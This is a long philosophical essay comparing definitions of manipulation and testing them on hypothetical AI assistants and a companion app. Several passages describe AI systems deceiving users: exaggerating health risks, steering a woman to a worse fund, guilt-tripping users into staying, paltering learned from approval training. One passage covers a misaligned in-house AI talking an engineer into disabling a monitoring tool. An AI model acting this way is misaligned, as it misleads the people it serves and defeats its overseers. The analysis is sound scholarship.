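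The philosopher Sarah Buss made a related argument in 2005, using romantic love as her main example. Someone falling in love may hide how keen he is, or try to seem more interesting than he feels. Buss thinks courtship often involves manipulation and may even require it. She argues that manipulation typically leaves people to make their own choices, so it doesn't deprive them of autonomy. She also argues that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all such treatment. In her view, when manipulation is wrong, this has relatively little to do with autonomy.

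One reply is that a person with false beliefs is less able to achieve the goals she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. Another is that manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as in courtship, is not wrongful. But anyone who gives the second reply accepts that some manipulation is not wrong, which is all a defender of a neutral definition needs.

Cohen's claim that manipulation isn't inherently bad is harder to establish. Surgeons have to cut people open, but a cut is still an injury. Similarly, small manipulations might be necessary for people to get along and still each be slightly bad. Cohen has to show that the manipulation in a friendly exchange is part of what makes the exchange good, rather than something bad that people accept in order to have one.

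His claim about what is typical also depends on what he counts as manipulation. If cheerful greetings and tactful exaggerations count, then most manipulation is harmless, because people do these things all day. Someone who doesn't regard a cheerful greeting as manipulation won't accept a tally that includes it. The psychologist David Buss uses the word even more broadly, more or less as a synonym for influence. This suits a scientific study of influence, but it makes it trivially true that manipulation is not typically bad, since influence isn't.

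Noggle, by contrast, thinks manipulation is bad because it leads people to make mistakes. The editors of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled a debate between him and Cohen for September 2026 and comments from four other authors for March 2027.

### Is manipulation itself ever what is wrong?

If manipulation isn't wrong by definition, something else has to explain why some manipulation is wrong. Most philosophers point to its effect on the target's reasoning. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) proposes instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. She calls this the reductive view.

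Suppose a con man tricks a woman into signing over her house. On the reductive view, he wrongs her because he takes her property without valid consent, and the trick is only his way of doing it. A poker player's bluff may affect an opponent's reasoning in much the same way, but it infringes none of the opponent's rights, so it isn't wrong.

Gibert argues that people can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. If she is right, the definition matters much less. A developer who agreed could check whether its models respect users' rights, such as a right to honest advice from a system that offers advice.

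The view has trouble with cases where manipulation seems wrong but infringes no obvious right. The mother who guilt-trips her grown son into coming home takes nothing that belongs to him, and she may not say anything false. If she wrongs him, Gibert has to identify the right she infringes. Gibert could propose a right not to be guilt-tripped, but without an independent reason to believe in that right, proposing it only restates the judgement that the mother was wrong.

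Massimo Renzo, who has criticised the reductive view, defends an alternative on which manipulation involves a wrong of its own. According to the encyclopedia, Renzo holds that a manipulator uses a person as a means in a special way, by exploiting her ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off, so that her own deliberation serves his purposes. For example, a burglar and a con man might take the same sum from a woman, but only the con man uses her own reasoning to get her to hand it over.

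Renzo applies this even to manipulation for the target's own good. When Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he helps her do what she had decided to do, but he doesn't leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue that goal. This would explain why it still seems better for him to use an honest method if he can. Gibert would need to find a right of Tonya's that Irving infringes, or deny that Irving does anything wrong.

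Gibert and Renzo's disagreement about why manipulation is wrong makes little difference to whether a definition should include wrongness, because both can leave it out. Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. This definition sets a standard for reasoning but doesn't mention wrongness.

### Does a neutral definition only move the problem?

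If manipulation is any non-rational influence, a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview is manipulating the employer, which seems odd. A defender of this definition can reply that this manipulation is innocent. Noggle objects that this reply leaves the problem unsolved, because the defender must still say what distinguishes innocent manipulation from wrongful manipulation, which is close to what people wanted from a definition.

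The oddness comes from how broad the definition is, and a descriptive definition need not be broad. The hidden-influence definition is too narrow, since it leaves out nagging. Cohen uses the interview example to object to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. He can use his own list to exclude the example, because everyone expects candidates to dress up, and an influence that people expect is further from a textbook case.

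How neutral this answer is depends on whether "expect" means to predict the influence or to regard it as acceptable. In a town where every landlord lies about damp, tenants will predict the lies, but it would be strange if that made the lies less manipulative. If Cohen says that the lies are unexpected because tenants are entitled to honesty, his answer relies on a moral judgement.

Klenk finds a similar problem in Sunstein's definition of an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. Sunstein's definition has no moral terms, but it is hard to say how much engagement is sufficient without a view about how people ought to influence one another. Klenk would rather use such a view to evaluate manipulation than to identify it.

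Moving the moral question out of the definition can also be an improvement, because people can then check separately whether manipulation occurred and whether it was wrong. Suppose two observers disagree about whether a salesman manipulated a customer. If they accept the hidden-influence definition, they can ask her what she noticed and find out how easily she could have discovered the rest. If they agree about that but still disagree about the salesman, their disagreement is about what salesmen may do, and they will have to give moral reasons rather than more facts about what she noticed. Under a moralized definition, they might argue for a long time without finding out whether they disagreed about the facts or about what is wrong.

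*Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay in a libertarian newsletter, describes the same procedure for coercion, identifying it without moral terms and then judging how much it matters in each case. It also mentions the main drawback: a word that applies everywhere can't be used to pick out what deserves criticism.

If a company monitored an AI system with a detector that flagged every warm greeting, the staff who reviewed the flags would spend most of their time on harmless conversations. To decide which flagged conversations mattered, they would still need the same moral judgements that a moralized definition requires. The advantage is that someone who rejected those judgements could still use the staff's record of what the system did.

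A morally neutral definition might also reduce the political bias that Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found in judgements about nudges. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that a message about it left out a known risk, even if they disagree about whether leaving it out was ethical. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

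### The four test cases

The smoker knows that the assistant is warning him, but not that it has exaggerated the risks. On the hidden-influence definition, whether this is manipulation depends on how easily he could discover the exaggeration. If a minute's search would give him the real figures, it may not be manipulation, which is odd, because the assistant does the same thing to him either way. On Cohen's account it is probably manipulation, since the assistant plays on his fear and conceals what it is doing, though the good result makes it a less typical case. Cohen could still think the assistant was right to do it. Gibert would ask whether someone who puts a factual question to an assistant has a right to an accurate answer.

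In the fund case, the woman could check every statement the assistant made and find that it was true. To notice the influence, she would have to find out what the assistant had left out, which is much harder. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence definition, and a fairly clear case on Cohen's list. It would still be manipulation on the hidden-influence definition if the assistant had used the same selective method to steer her to the better fund, because the influence would be just as hidden.

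The algebra tutor changes the pupil's beliefs openly, at her request and in the way she expects. This isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence definition, and on Cohen's account it is far from a typical case. Only a usage as broad as David Buss's would include it, and a detector built on that usage couldn't distinguish the tutor from the assistant that recommended the worse fund.

The companion app is a harder case for the hidden-influence definition. A user who gets a farewell message pleading with her to stay can see the plea, but she probably doesn't know that the app sends such messages because data showed that they keep people talking. Whether the app manipulates her under this definition depends on whether the message itself or the reason for sending it has to be hidden.

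Cohen writes about manipulation between people, but his list extends naturally to the app. The app has no intentions, so it lacks two of the ten features. But it exploits users' guilt and hides the reason for its wording, and few people expect a guilt trip from software. None of the features is necessary, so the app can count as manipulating its users without having any intentions. People can say so without knowing how careful the company was, although they would need to know that before blaming the company.

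## Manipulation as influence that harms the target

On Cohen's account, an act can be manipulation without harming the target. Other writers count an act as manipulation only if it damages the target's interests. They usually add a condition about how the influence works, because honest influence can also leave people worse off.

### Barnhill's definition

Anne Barnhill proposed a much-cited definition of this kind in 2014. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest" or are likely not to be in her self-interest in that situation.

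The word "directly" in Barnhill's definition seems to exclude influence that only changes the target's situation. *Manipulation and Influence* gives the example of someone who wants a library room to himself and turns up the heating so that other people go elsewhere. The thesis counts this as a simple kind of manipulation by pressure. But the others are responding sensibly to a hot room, so Barnhill's definition probably doesn't cover it.

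The ideals come from Noggle's early account, which also includes an ideal for desires. A desire falls short of it if the desire doesn't match the person's reasons. The colleague who pours drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, for example, makes her want a drink more than she has reason to. Noggle's 1996 definition covers any attempt to make someone fall short of an ideal, whereas Barnhill's wording requires that the target actually fall short.

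Barnhill's main addition is the clause about self-interest. Suppose a friend tells a nervous best man that he looks calm, knowing that he doesn't. The false belief will probably help him get through his speech. The remark is manipulative on Noggle's early definition but probably not on Barnhill's.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk reads the clause as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest, but the wording is weaker than that. A pointless lie may fail to serve the target's interests without damaging them. "Typically" describes the way she falls short, not what happens to her on this occasion, so a mistake of a kind that usually hurts people can still count when it happens to do her good.

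This makes the definition more plausible but harder to apply, because any mistake can be classified in several ways. The smoker in the test case ends up with a false belief about his health, and false beliefs about health typically hurt people. But he overestimates the danger of smoking, and smokers who make that mistake typically benefit from it. The definition doesn't specify which classification to use.

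### Definitions for AI systems

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) drew on this debate for an early definition of manipulation by AI systems that communicate in language. It counts a system's communication as manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or the system pressured her by attaching a penalty to refusal, as a chatbot might by threatening to stop talking to her. A response benefits the system if it serves the system's objective, for instance by earning it more reward in training. This requirement is meant to separate systematic manipulation from random error.

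This definition doesn't require the person to end up worse off, although *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes its three reasons as specific notions of harm. The cost it mentions is for refusing, and complying may be good for her. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers behaviour that doesn't harm her, such as showing her images of the dangers of smoking. They say they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps people, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They also admit that the definition may be too broad, since it could include a sad story or a joke that depends on a momentary false belief.

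Definitions of manipulation by AI still differ on whether harm is required. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, and treats harm as a possible consequence. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes harm part of the definition. It considers an AI system that works inside the company developing it and pursues goals the company doesn't share. Such a system carries out a manipulation attack when it tries to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the system but harm the employee or the company. This condition is broader than one that refers only to the target's interests, because an engineer talked into switching off a monitoring tool may lose nothing herself even if the company is harmed.

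### Costs and benefits without morality

Some researchers in linguistics and biology define manipulation, or something close to it, by who gains and who loses. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President!*, call communication manipulative if it benefits only the speaker and is costly for the hearer, and persuasive if the hearer gains or breaks even. They credit this approach to Reboul. But Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, calls an exchange exploitative if the speaker gains at the hearer's expense, and says that manipulation "needs not be costly to the hearer". The speaker only has to benefit by getting the hearer to do or believe something she otherwise wouldn't.

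Knowing who benefits and who loses isn't enough to tell whether someone was manipulated. A student might ask an acquaintance to help him move house and be honest about how heavy the boxes are. He hasn't manipulated the acquaintance, even if only the student benefits and the acquaintance loses a Saturday.

It is also hard to measure what listeners lose. Garassino and colleagues compared speeches by French and Italian politicians with speeches written by ChatGPT-4, looking for presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted. When Giorgia Meloni promises to smash "the Euromonster", for example, she takes for granted that there is one. ChatGPT's speeches contained many ideologically loaded presuppositions. But the researchers identified these by their wording and function and did not measure any loss to listeners, so they called them only "potentially manipulative".

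Biologists apply the same idea to organisms that nobody would blame. Many bacteria release a chemical signal and change their behaviour once enough of it has built up around them. *Dishonest Signaling in Microbial Conflicts* investigates whether a competing species could benefit by releasing the same chemical to disrupt this system. Biologists call a signal dishonest if it evolved to harm the receiver for the sender's benefit, and the term doesn't imply conscious intention.

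One influential view treated animal signals in general as manipulation, almost as if the receiver lost whatever the sender gained. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* objects that this view portrays receivers as too passive. If responding to a signal leaves receivers worse off, they should evolve "sales resistance" to it.

These definitions show that a harm condition need not be moral. But evolutionary biology ultimately defines harm as reduced survival or fewer offspring, and there is no equally settled measure of how well a person's life is going.

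### Worse off than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a widely accepted philosophical account of harm into a formula that AI systems could use. On this account, an act harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the simplest case:

harm = max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

U measures how well off she is, and the default is the action used for comparison. If she would have been worse off under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. If the outcome of the default is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible outcomes.

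Suppose the woman in the fund case would have earned 5% without the assistant's advice, but earns 2% after following it. If her return measures how well off she is, the harm is max{0, 5 − 2}, or 3 percentage points. Now suppose that without the assistant she would have followed a rival adviser's recommendation and earned 1%. The harm becomes max{0, 1 − 2}, which is zero, and the assistant has benefited her by 1 percentage point, even though it told her and left out the same things in both versions.

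Richens and colleagues discuss a theft with the same structure. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve didn't rob Bob, so if Alice hadn't either, he would still have his clubs. In the fund case, the rival never advised the woman. If the comparison leaves the rival out, the woman would have earned 5% and the harm is again 3 points.

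But this isn't always the right comparison. Suppose someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. If we hold fixed the fact that the torturer didn't kill him, the captive would have lived without the shooting, so the shooting harmed him. Many people would say it didn't harm him overall, because the realistic alternative was worse. Richens and colleagues conclude that these are different kinds of harm, and that the person asking has to specify which one she means.

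They also don't offer a general method for choosing the default, and some of their own choices depend on what people owe each other. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but a shop clerk harms him by withholding clubs he has paid for. By the same reasoning, the right comparison in the fund case might be with the honest advice the woman was entitled to. That would reintroduce the kind of moral baseline that Wertheimer used for coercion, although a harm condition was supposed to avoid moral judgements.

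The formula does help distinguish harm from average results. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But the mild drug harms nobody, while the strong one kills some who would have recovered without it, 10% of all patients.

If an AI assistant frightened thousands of smokers with an exaggerated health warning, most might quit, while a few might despair and stop seeing their doctors. If influence must actually harm its target to count as manipulation, the assistant would have manipulated only those few, although it told everyone the same thing.

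### The case for a harm condition

The best argument for including harm in the definition is that it matches why people worry about manipulation. They want to prevent lost savings and damaged health, and most do not want to ban sad stories. Carroll and colleagues say that one of the main goals of characterising manipulation by AI is to detect and prevent harmful manipulation.

A more cautious approach treats all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would then be manipulating them, even though teaching is meant to change what pupils believe. A harm condition excludes such programs without requiring a theory of rational persuasion. The EU's AI Act also uses a harm condition to limit its ban on manipulative AI.

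But people can focus on harm without making it part of the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation without mentioning harm and then focuses on "harmful manipulation". A regulator who bans harmful manipulation prevents the same harm as one who defines manipulation as harmful and bans it, and can still say that the assistant manipulated the smoker.

### Manipulation that does good

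The smoker's case is a problem for the condition because the assistant deliberately misleads him and he is better off as a result. Paternalistic nudges, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, raise the same problem because they are meant to get people to make better choices for themselves. Some nudges only inform people, but others rely on habits they may not notice. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people tend to leave defaults alone. This mainly benefits other people, so it is a better example of harmless influence than of influence that helps the target.

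Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudging argue that the cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so putting fruit there can't be manipulation. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who still has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

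The encyclopedia also points out that showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative. It doesn't seem to settle whether the nudge is manipulative at all, either. If harm were part of the meaning of "manipulation", the manager could end the argument by showing that customers were healthier.

A defender of the harm condition could say that people are suspicious of nudges because their designers often misjudge what is good for others. That may explain some of the suspicion, but it doesn't apply to the smoker, since quitting was clearly good for him.

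### Failed attempts and delayed harm

A harm condition also makes manipulation depend on luck. Suppose a con man uses lies to persuade a retired teacher to buy shares he believes are worthless, but the company then strikes oil and she ends up richer. On the strict version of the condition, he only tried to manipulate her. That would be a natural description if she had seen through him, but she believed his lies and bought the shares.

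One solution is expected harm, which Richens and colleagues calculate by averaging over the possible outcomes before anyone knows which will occur. The shares were very likely to fail, so the expected harm was high when he sold them. Barnhill's reference to what is likely in the circumstances has a similar effect. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* avoids the problem by counting attempts. Both approaches lose part of the condition's original appeal, because they also include cases where the target lost nothing.

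Expected harm is hard to estimate when damage builds up slowly. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system, which chooses what posts or videos to show people, can't make someone addicted with a single recommendation, though a long series might. Someone who checked each recommendation separately could find no harm. Akbulut and colleagues add that losses that matter little to individuals may be serious across a whole society. They also note that a developer testing a model before release can reliably observe its behavior, but most of the consequences haven't happened yet.

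### Is lost autonomy a harm?

Defenders of a harm condition can try to cover the smoker's case by counting his loss of autonomy as a harm. Carroll and colleagues mention the argument that beneficial manipulation is often harmful because it overrides autonomy or rational deliberation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for detecting manipulative AI behaviour, lists "Autonomy Harm" alongside economic and physical harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm. On this view, the assistant harmed the smoker by depriving him of the chance to decide based on the facts.

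Making one's own decisions is plausibly part of a good life. But on the counterfactual account, an act harms someone overall only if it leaves her worse off on balance. Suppose the smoker loses 1 point of wellbeing because the assistant distorted his decision, and gains 10 from better health. He is 9 points better off than he would otherwise have been, so the assistant still hasn't harmed him overall. To count him as harmed, a defender would have to say either that his loss of autonomy outweighs the gain in health, which is hard to believe, or that any loss counts as harm, even when a larger gain outweighs it.

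If any loss counts as harm, a harm condition excludes almost nothing, since even a good algebra lesson takes up an hour the pupil could have spent with her friends. A defender of the condition could count only losses of autonomy. But most definitions with a harm condition already require that the influence undermine the target's reasoning in some way. If undermining the target's reasoning is itself the harm, the harm condition adds nothing.

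The condition could still exclude some cases, because some manipulation may increase autonomy. In an example from the encyclopedia, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at reflecting on her own decisions. She may gain autonomy over her whole life, so the condition would exclude this case. But the teacher still seems to have manipulated her, so the original objection returns. If only her autonomy at the moment of choice matters, the teacher harmed her, but anyone who undermines a person's reasoning harms them in the same way, so the condition again excludes nothing.

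### The four test cases

Under a strict harm condition, the assistant doesn't manipulate the smoker, because he is healthier than he would have been. Barnhill's definition could count this as manipulation if a false belief about health is the relevant kind of mistake. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the answer depends partly on whether his quitting served the assistant's objective.

In the fund case, the assistant manipulates the woman if we compare her return with the 5% she would have earned without its advice, but not if we compare it with the rival's 1%. If the assistant had used equally selective facts to steer her to the better fund, it wouldn't have harmed her, so on this definition it wouldn't have manipulated her. On the hidden-influence definition, both versions are manipulation.

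If manipulation is influence that harms its target, an AI tutor that leaves a pupil better off by teaching her algebra doesn't manipulate her. But if she took the lesson instead of revising for a chemistry exam, and then failed the exam, the tutor might have harmed her. The definition therefore also needs a condition about method, to exclude honest teaching that happens to turn out badly.

For the companion app, the harm condition has the advantage that it doesn't require the app to have intentions or the company to have been careless. But the harm may be tiny. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a guilt-inducing farewell kept people less than half a minute longer, on average, than a neutral one. At that rate, someone who said goodbye once a night would lose less than three hours a year. A definition that required significant harm would probably exclude this, unless the app also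 kept her from sleep or from other people. To find out whether it did, an observer would have to know how she would have spent her evenings if the app had just said goodnight.

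## Manipulation as causing or ignoring faulty reasoning

Suppose someone stays on the companion app because its farewell made her feel guilty. The mistake in her thinking is easy to identify, even if it is hard to say how the extra minutes harmed her. She owes the app nothing, so she has no reason to feel guilty about leaving. Faulty-reasoning accounts define manipulation as causing such mistakes or being indifferent to them. Their defenders then explain why manipulation is bad, when it is, by explaining why standards of reasoning matter.

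### From levers to mistakes

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) lists eight varied cases of manipulation. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer to get someone's life savings. In another, an adult sulks until a friend gives in. In a third, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Several of the cases involve no deception, so Noggle needed something else that they all share. He proposed that each manipulator tries to lead someone astray by moving one of three psychological "levers" (belief, desire and emotion) away from its ideal setting.

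In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The reminder is true, but it draws her attention to something that has nothing to do with the holidays.

On this definition, the same technique can be manipulation in one setting and help in another. Skinner's students used conditioning to give him a desire he had no reason to have, while a therapist might use it to help a patient want what she already thinks she should want. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be trying to distort a listener's judgement or to get him to give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle concludes that no list of techniques could define manipulation. If he is right, the manipulative cues a developer counts in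 a chatbot's messages are only signs of manipulation, and some will be false alarms.

The 1996 definition has trouble accounting for manipulation by pressure. A father whose daughter nags him into buying her a phone may end up with no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, widens the definition to cover such cases. On its Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. One kind of mistake is weakness of will, or akrasia, which means choosing against one's own judgement about what is best. The father still thinks he shouldn't buy the phone, but he buys it because he is worn out. The account covers both trickery, which produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure, which produces a faulty choice, because both work by inducing mistakes.

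But people who give in to pressure aren't always weak-willed. The father might decide that a month of quiet evenings is worth the price of a phone. A patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with her doctor might be right that the relationship matters more than her doubts about the drug. Given the pressure they are under, it is hard to find a mistake in either choice. Noggle could say that they aren't manipulated, but nagging still seems manipulative when the target gives in after weighing the costs and benefits. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle grants that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people.

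### Reasons, and failing to respond to them

Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo describe the failure in terms of reasons. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, so the target's own reasoning needn't suffer. Suppose an estate agent who says whatever will sell a house tells a buyer that the street is quiet, which is true and relevant. The buyer may reason well from that fact, so Hanna's condition isn't met, but the agent chose to mention it without regard to whether it was a good reason.

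On Renzo's definition, a manipulator can make someone fall short in responding to her reasons in two ways. The target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. The second way matters for manipulation that benefits the target. A man who stops smoking because of an invented statistic does what he has reason to do, but for a bad reason, so Renzo can count him as manipulated without claiming that quitting was a mistake.

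All three need to specify which kinds of reasons count. Suppose a fundraiser shames a rich man into giving a large sum to a hospital. He had a strong moral reason to give and perhaps no selfish one. The shaming may have brought his decision closer to what his reasons supported if moral reasons count, but it made the decision worse if only his own interests count. According to the encyclopedia, the question of which reasons count is still open, and accounts of this type are difficult to evaluate until it is answered.

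### Whose standard counts?

A related dispute is about who sets the standard for faulty reasoning. Suppose a financial adviser sincerely but wrongly believes that the banks are about to collapse. He shows a retired client photographs of crowds outside closed banks until she is frightened enough to withdraw her savings. Did he manipulate her?

On Noggle's 1996 definition, the adviser didn't manipulate her, because what matters is the state of mind that the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. The adviser thinks fear is the right response to the situation, so he isn't trying to lead her astray. Noggle's main argument is a parallel with lying. A person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong, but he isn't lying. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. An influencer may not know what is objectively true or fitting,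 but he can at least know what he thinks. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, says one attraction of this approach is that it avoids difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

Hanna prefers an objective standard. The client's fear is baseless whatever the adviser thinks, and he used frightening pictures to produce it, so by this standard he manipulated her. An honest expert who argued carefully from evidence that later turned out to be wrong would not have manipulated her, because Hanna also requires non-rational means.

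Noggle accepts the uncomfortable result that a racist who spreads fear of another race doesn't manipulate anyone if he believes everything he says. Noggle adds that such a person may be worse than a cynic who only pretends to be racist, since holding the belief can itself be immoral. He gave the same answer when Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who believes in his own non-rational advertisements. But suppose a sincere racist and a cynical politician deliver the same leaflet to the same homes. The residents end up with the same baseless fear for the same reasons, so it would be strange to say that only the politician manipulated them.

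The objective standard can also be too narrow, missing manipulation when the manipulator happens to be right. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk imagines that Othello's wife really has been unfaithful, so the belief Iago plants in him is true. Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. Noggle can explain this complaint because Iago was trying to deceive him. Defenders of an objective standard can explain it only if their standard requires beliefs to be well supported as well as true, since a belief based on a planted handkerchief is badly supported even when it is true.

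A third option, which sounds respectful, is to use the target's own standard. But then nobody could guilt-trip a woman whose family has taught her to feel guilty about everything, because she would regard almost any guilt as fitting. Anne Barnhill thinks people don't use the word "manipulation" consistently enough to settle which standard is right. One of her examples, which Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats, is a father who keeps telling his grown daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. Barnhill and Klenk both treat this as manipulation, but by Noggle's 1996 test it isn't, because the father thinks she ought to feel guilty about worrying them.

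The influencer's standard seems better for deciding whether to blame somebody, and the objective standard for deciding whether somebody needs protecting. Noggle admits that his own test is hard to apply. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, an observer has to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that society would do better to teach people to feel guilty about manipulating others than to set up a system of punishment. A consumer protection agency can't rely on such a test, and the test doesn't help with a chatbot that may not have any view about how angry its users should be.

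### Indifference in place of intention

Some philosophers had already doubted that a manipulator must intend to lead anyone astray. Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that it is enough for the manipulator to aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly why she sends them, although she doesn't consciously intend it.

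Klenk's indifference view builds on this idea. As *(Online) Manipulation* states it, a manipulator aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. The car salesman who plays on his customers' pride needn't want them to make a mistake. He might think the expensive model is right for them, but he appeals to their pride because it sells cars.

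So someone can care whether the target has good reasons and still manipulate her. Parents who trick a small child into eating vegetables know that vegetables are good for her, but they choose the trick because it works, so on this view they are manipulating her. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly distinguished liars, who want people to believe something false, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk thinks manipulators are more like bullshitters. He originally called the view "careless influence" but later preferred "indifference", because a manipulator may plan every detail and be careless only about reasons.

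The indifference view can also apply without reference to a manipulator's mental states. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests asking what function a means of influence has. For example, some website owners use software that tries out different page designs on visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winning design may be one that makes a subscription very hard to cancel. The owner didn't intend to trick anybody, so this isn't manipulation on Noggle's account. It does count as manipulation on the indifference view, because the software chose the design for its effect on sales, regardless of what the design showed customers or hid from them.

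The companion app works the same way. If jokes or riddles had kept people talking longer, it would have sent those instead of guilt trips. Nothing in the process checked whether a message gave anyone a reason to stay. The app therefore manipulates its users even if it has no intentions and its designers took all reasonable care.

The definition may cover too much. Most sellers don't choose their methods in order to reveal reasons to buyers, and Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions will count as manipulative. *(Online) Manipulation* replies that manipulation isn't a negative concept. This is consistent, but it is hard to square with the later paper, which calls manipulation a morally dubious form of influence and criticises other definitions for including innocent cases, such as dressing up for a job interview. A candidate may hope that his suit shows he takes the job seriously,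 but if he would wear it anyway, simply because interviewers like suits, he seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions. The indifference view handles automated systems better than its rivals do, but it still produces false positives.

### What the indifference view asks of a designer

Klenk asks how a designer of generative AI could tell whether an output is manipulative. In his example, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of what he ordered for dinner. The designer can't tell from the text alone, because a sentence like "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk therefore doubts that a text classifier could reliably recognise manipulation unless it also took account of how the text came about.

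A designer has to ask why the system uses this means of influence rather than another. Klenk discusses the notifications that the meditation app Headspace sends to its users. The notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them even without giving users a reason to meditate, because notifications get people to open the app. For a generative model, Klenk proposes comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. With that aim, the health assistant might have said that the meal contained more salt than the user's doctor recommends. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. Somebody has to work out what the reason-revealing answer would have been, which is easy enough for a question about salt but much harder for one about whether to leave a marriage.

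The designer also has to look at what the system's training rewards. If training rewards a sales assistant for purchases, any reasons it gives customers are a by-product, and it will drop them whenever something else sells better. In early 2024 Klenk treated systems tuned to influence people as a future possibility, but training on human approval was already common. Liang and colleagues found that such training can encourage paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. People approve of both clear explanations and flattery, so a model trained on their ratings has learned partly to reveal reasons and partly to please. The view includes no standard for how much it must have learned to reveal reasons.

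Some familiar remedies would not help. A company could deal with hidden influence by telling users that it optimises its farewells to keep them talking, but the farewells would still serve the same purpose. Training the model on people's ratings of outputs as manipulative or acceptable works only if people can spot manipulation, and Klenk notes that their record is questionable. Since a system may change after its release, the designer would have to keep checking it.

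Klenk admits that the view might imply that every generative AI system is manipulative. If a model only produces likely text, it never aims to reveal reasons, so even a lucid proof would count as manipulation, just as a guilt trip would. The definition would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones. The best solution is probably to apply the test to what developers train and deploy a model to do, since a developer can select for good explanations even if the model has no aims of its own.

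### Do standards of reasoning bring values back in?

Noggle's standards seem to depend less on moral judgement than a requirement of wrongness does, and to be easier to apply than a requirement of harm. But he concedes that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant to a choice, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance, so applying his standards often requires a judgement about what matters.

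In one of Noggle's own examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks until she agrees to go where he wants. According to Noggle, the sulking makes Hansel's preference weigh more in her decision than it should. It doesn't change her beliefs, since she already knew what he preferred. But his preference should weigh less only because they have a fair arrangement and he chose last time, so the standard for good attention in this case comes from fairness.

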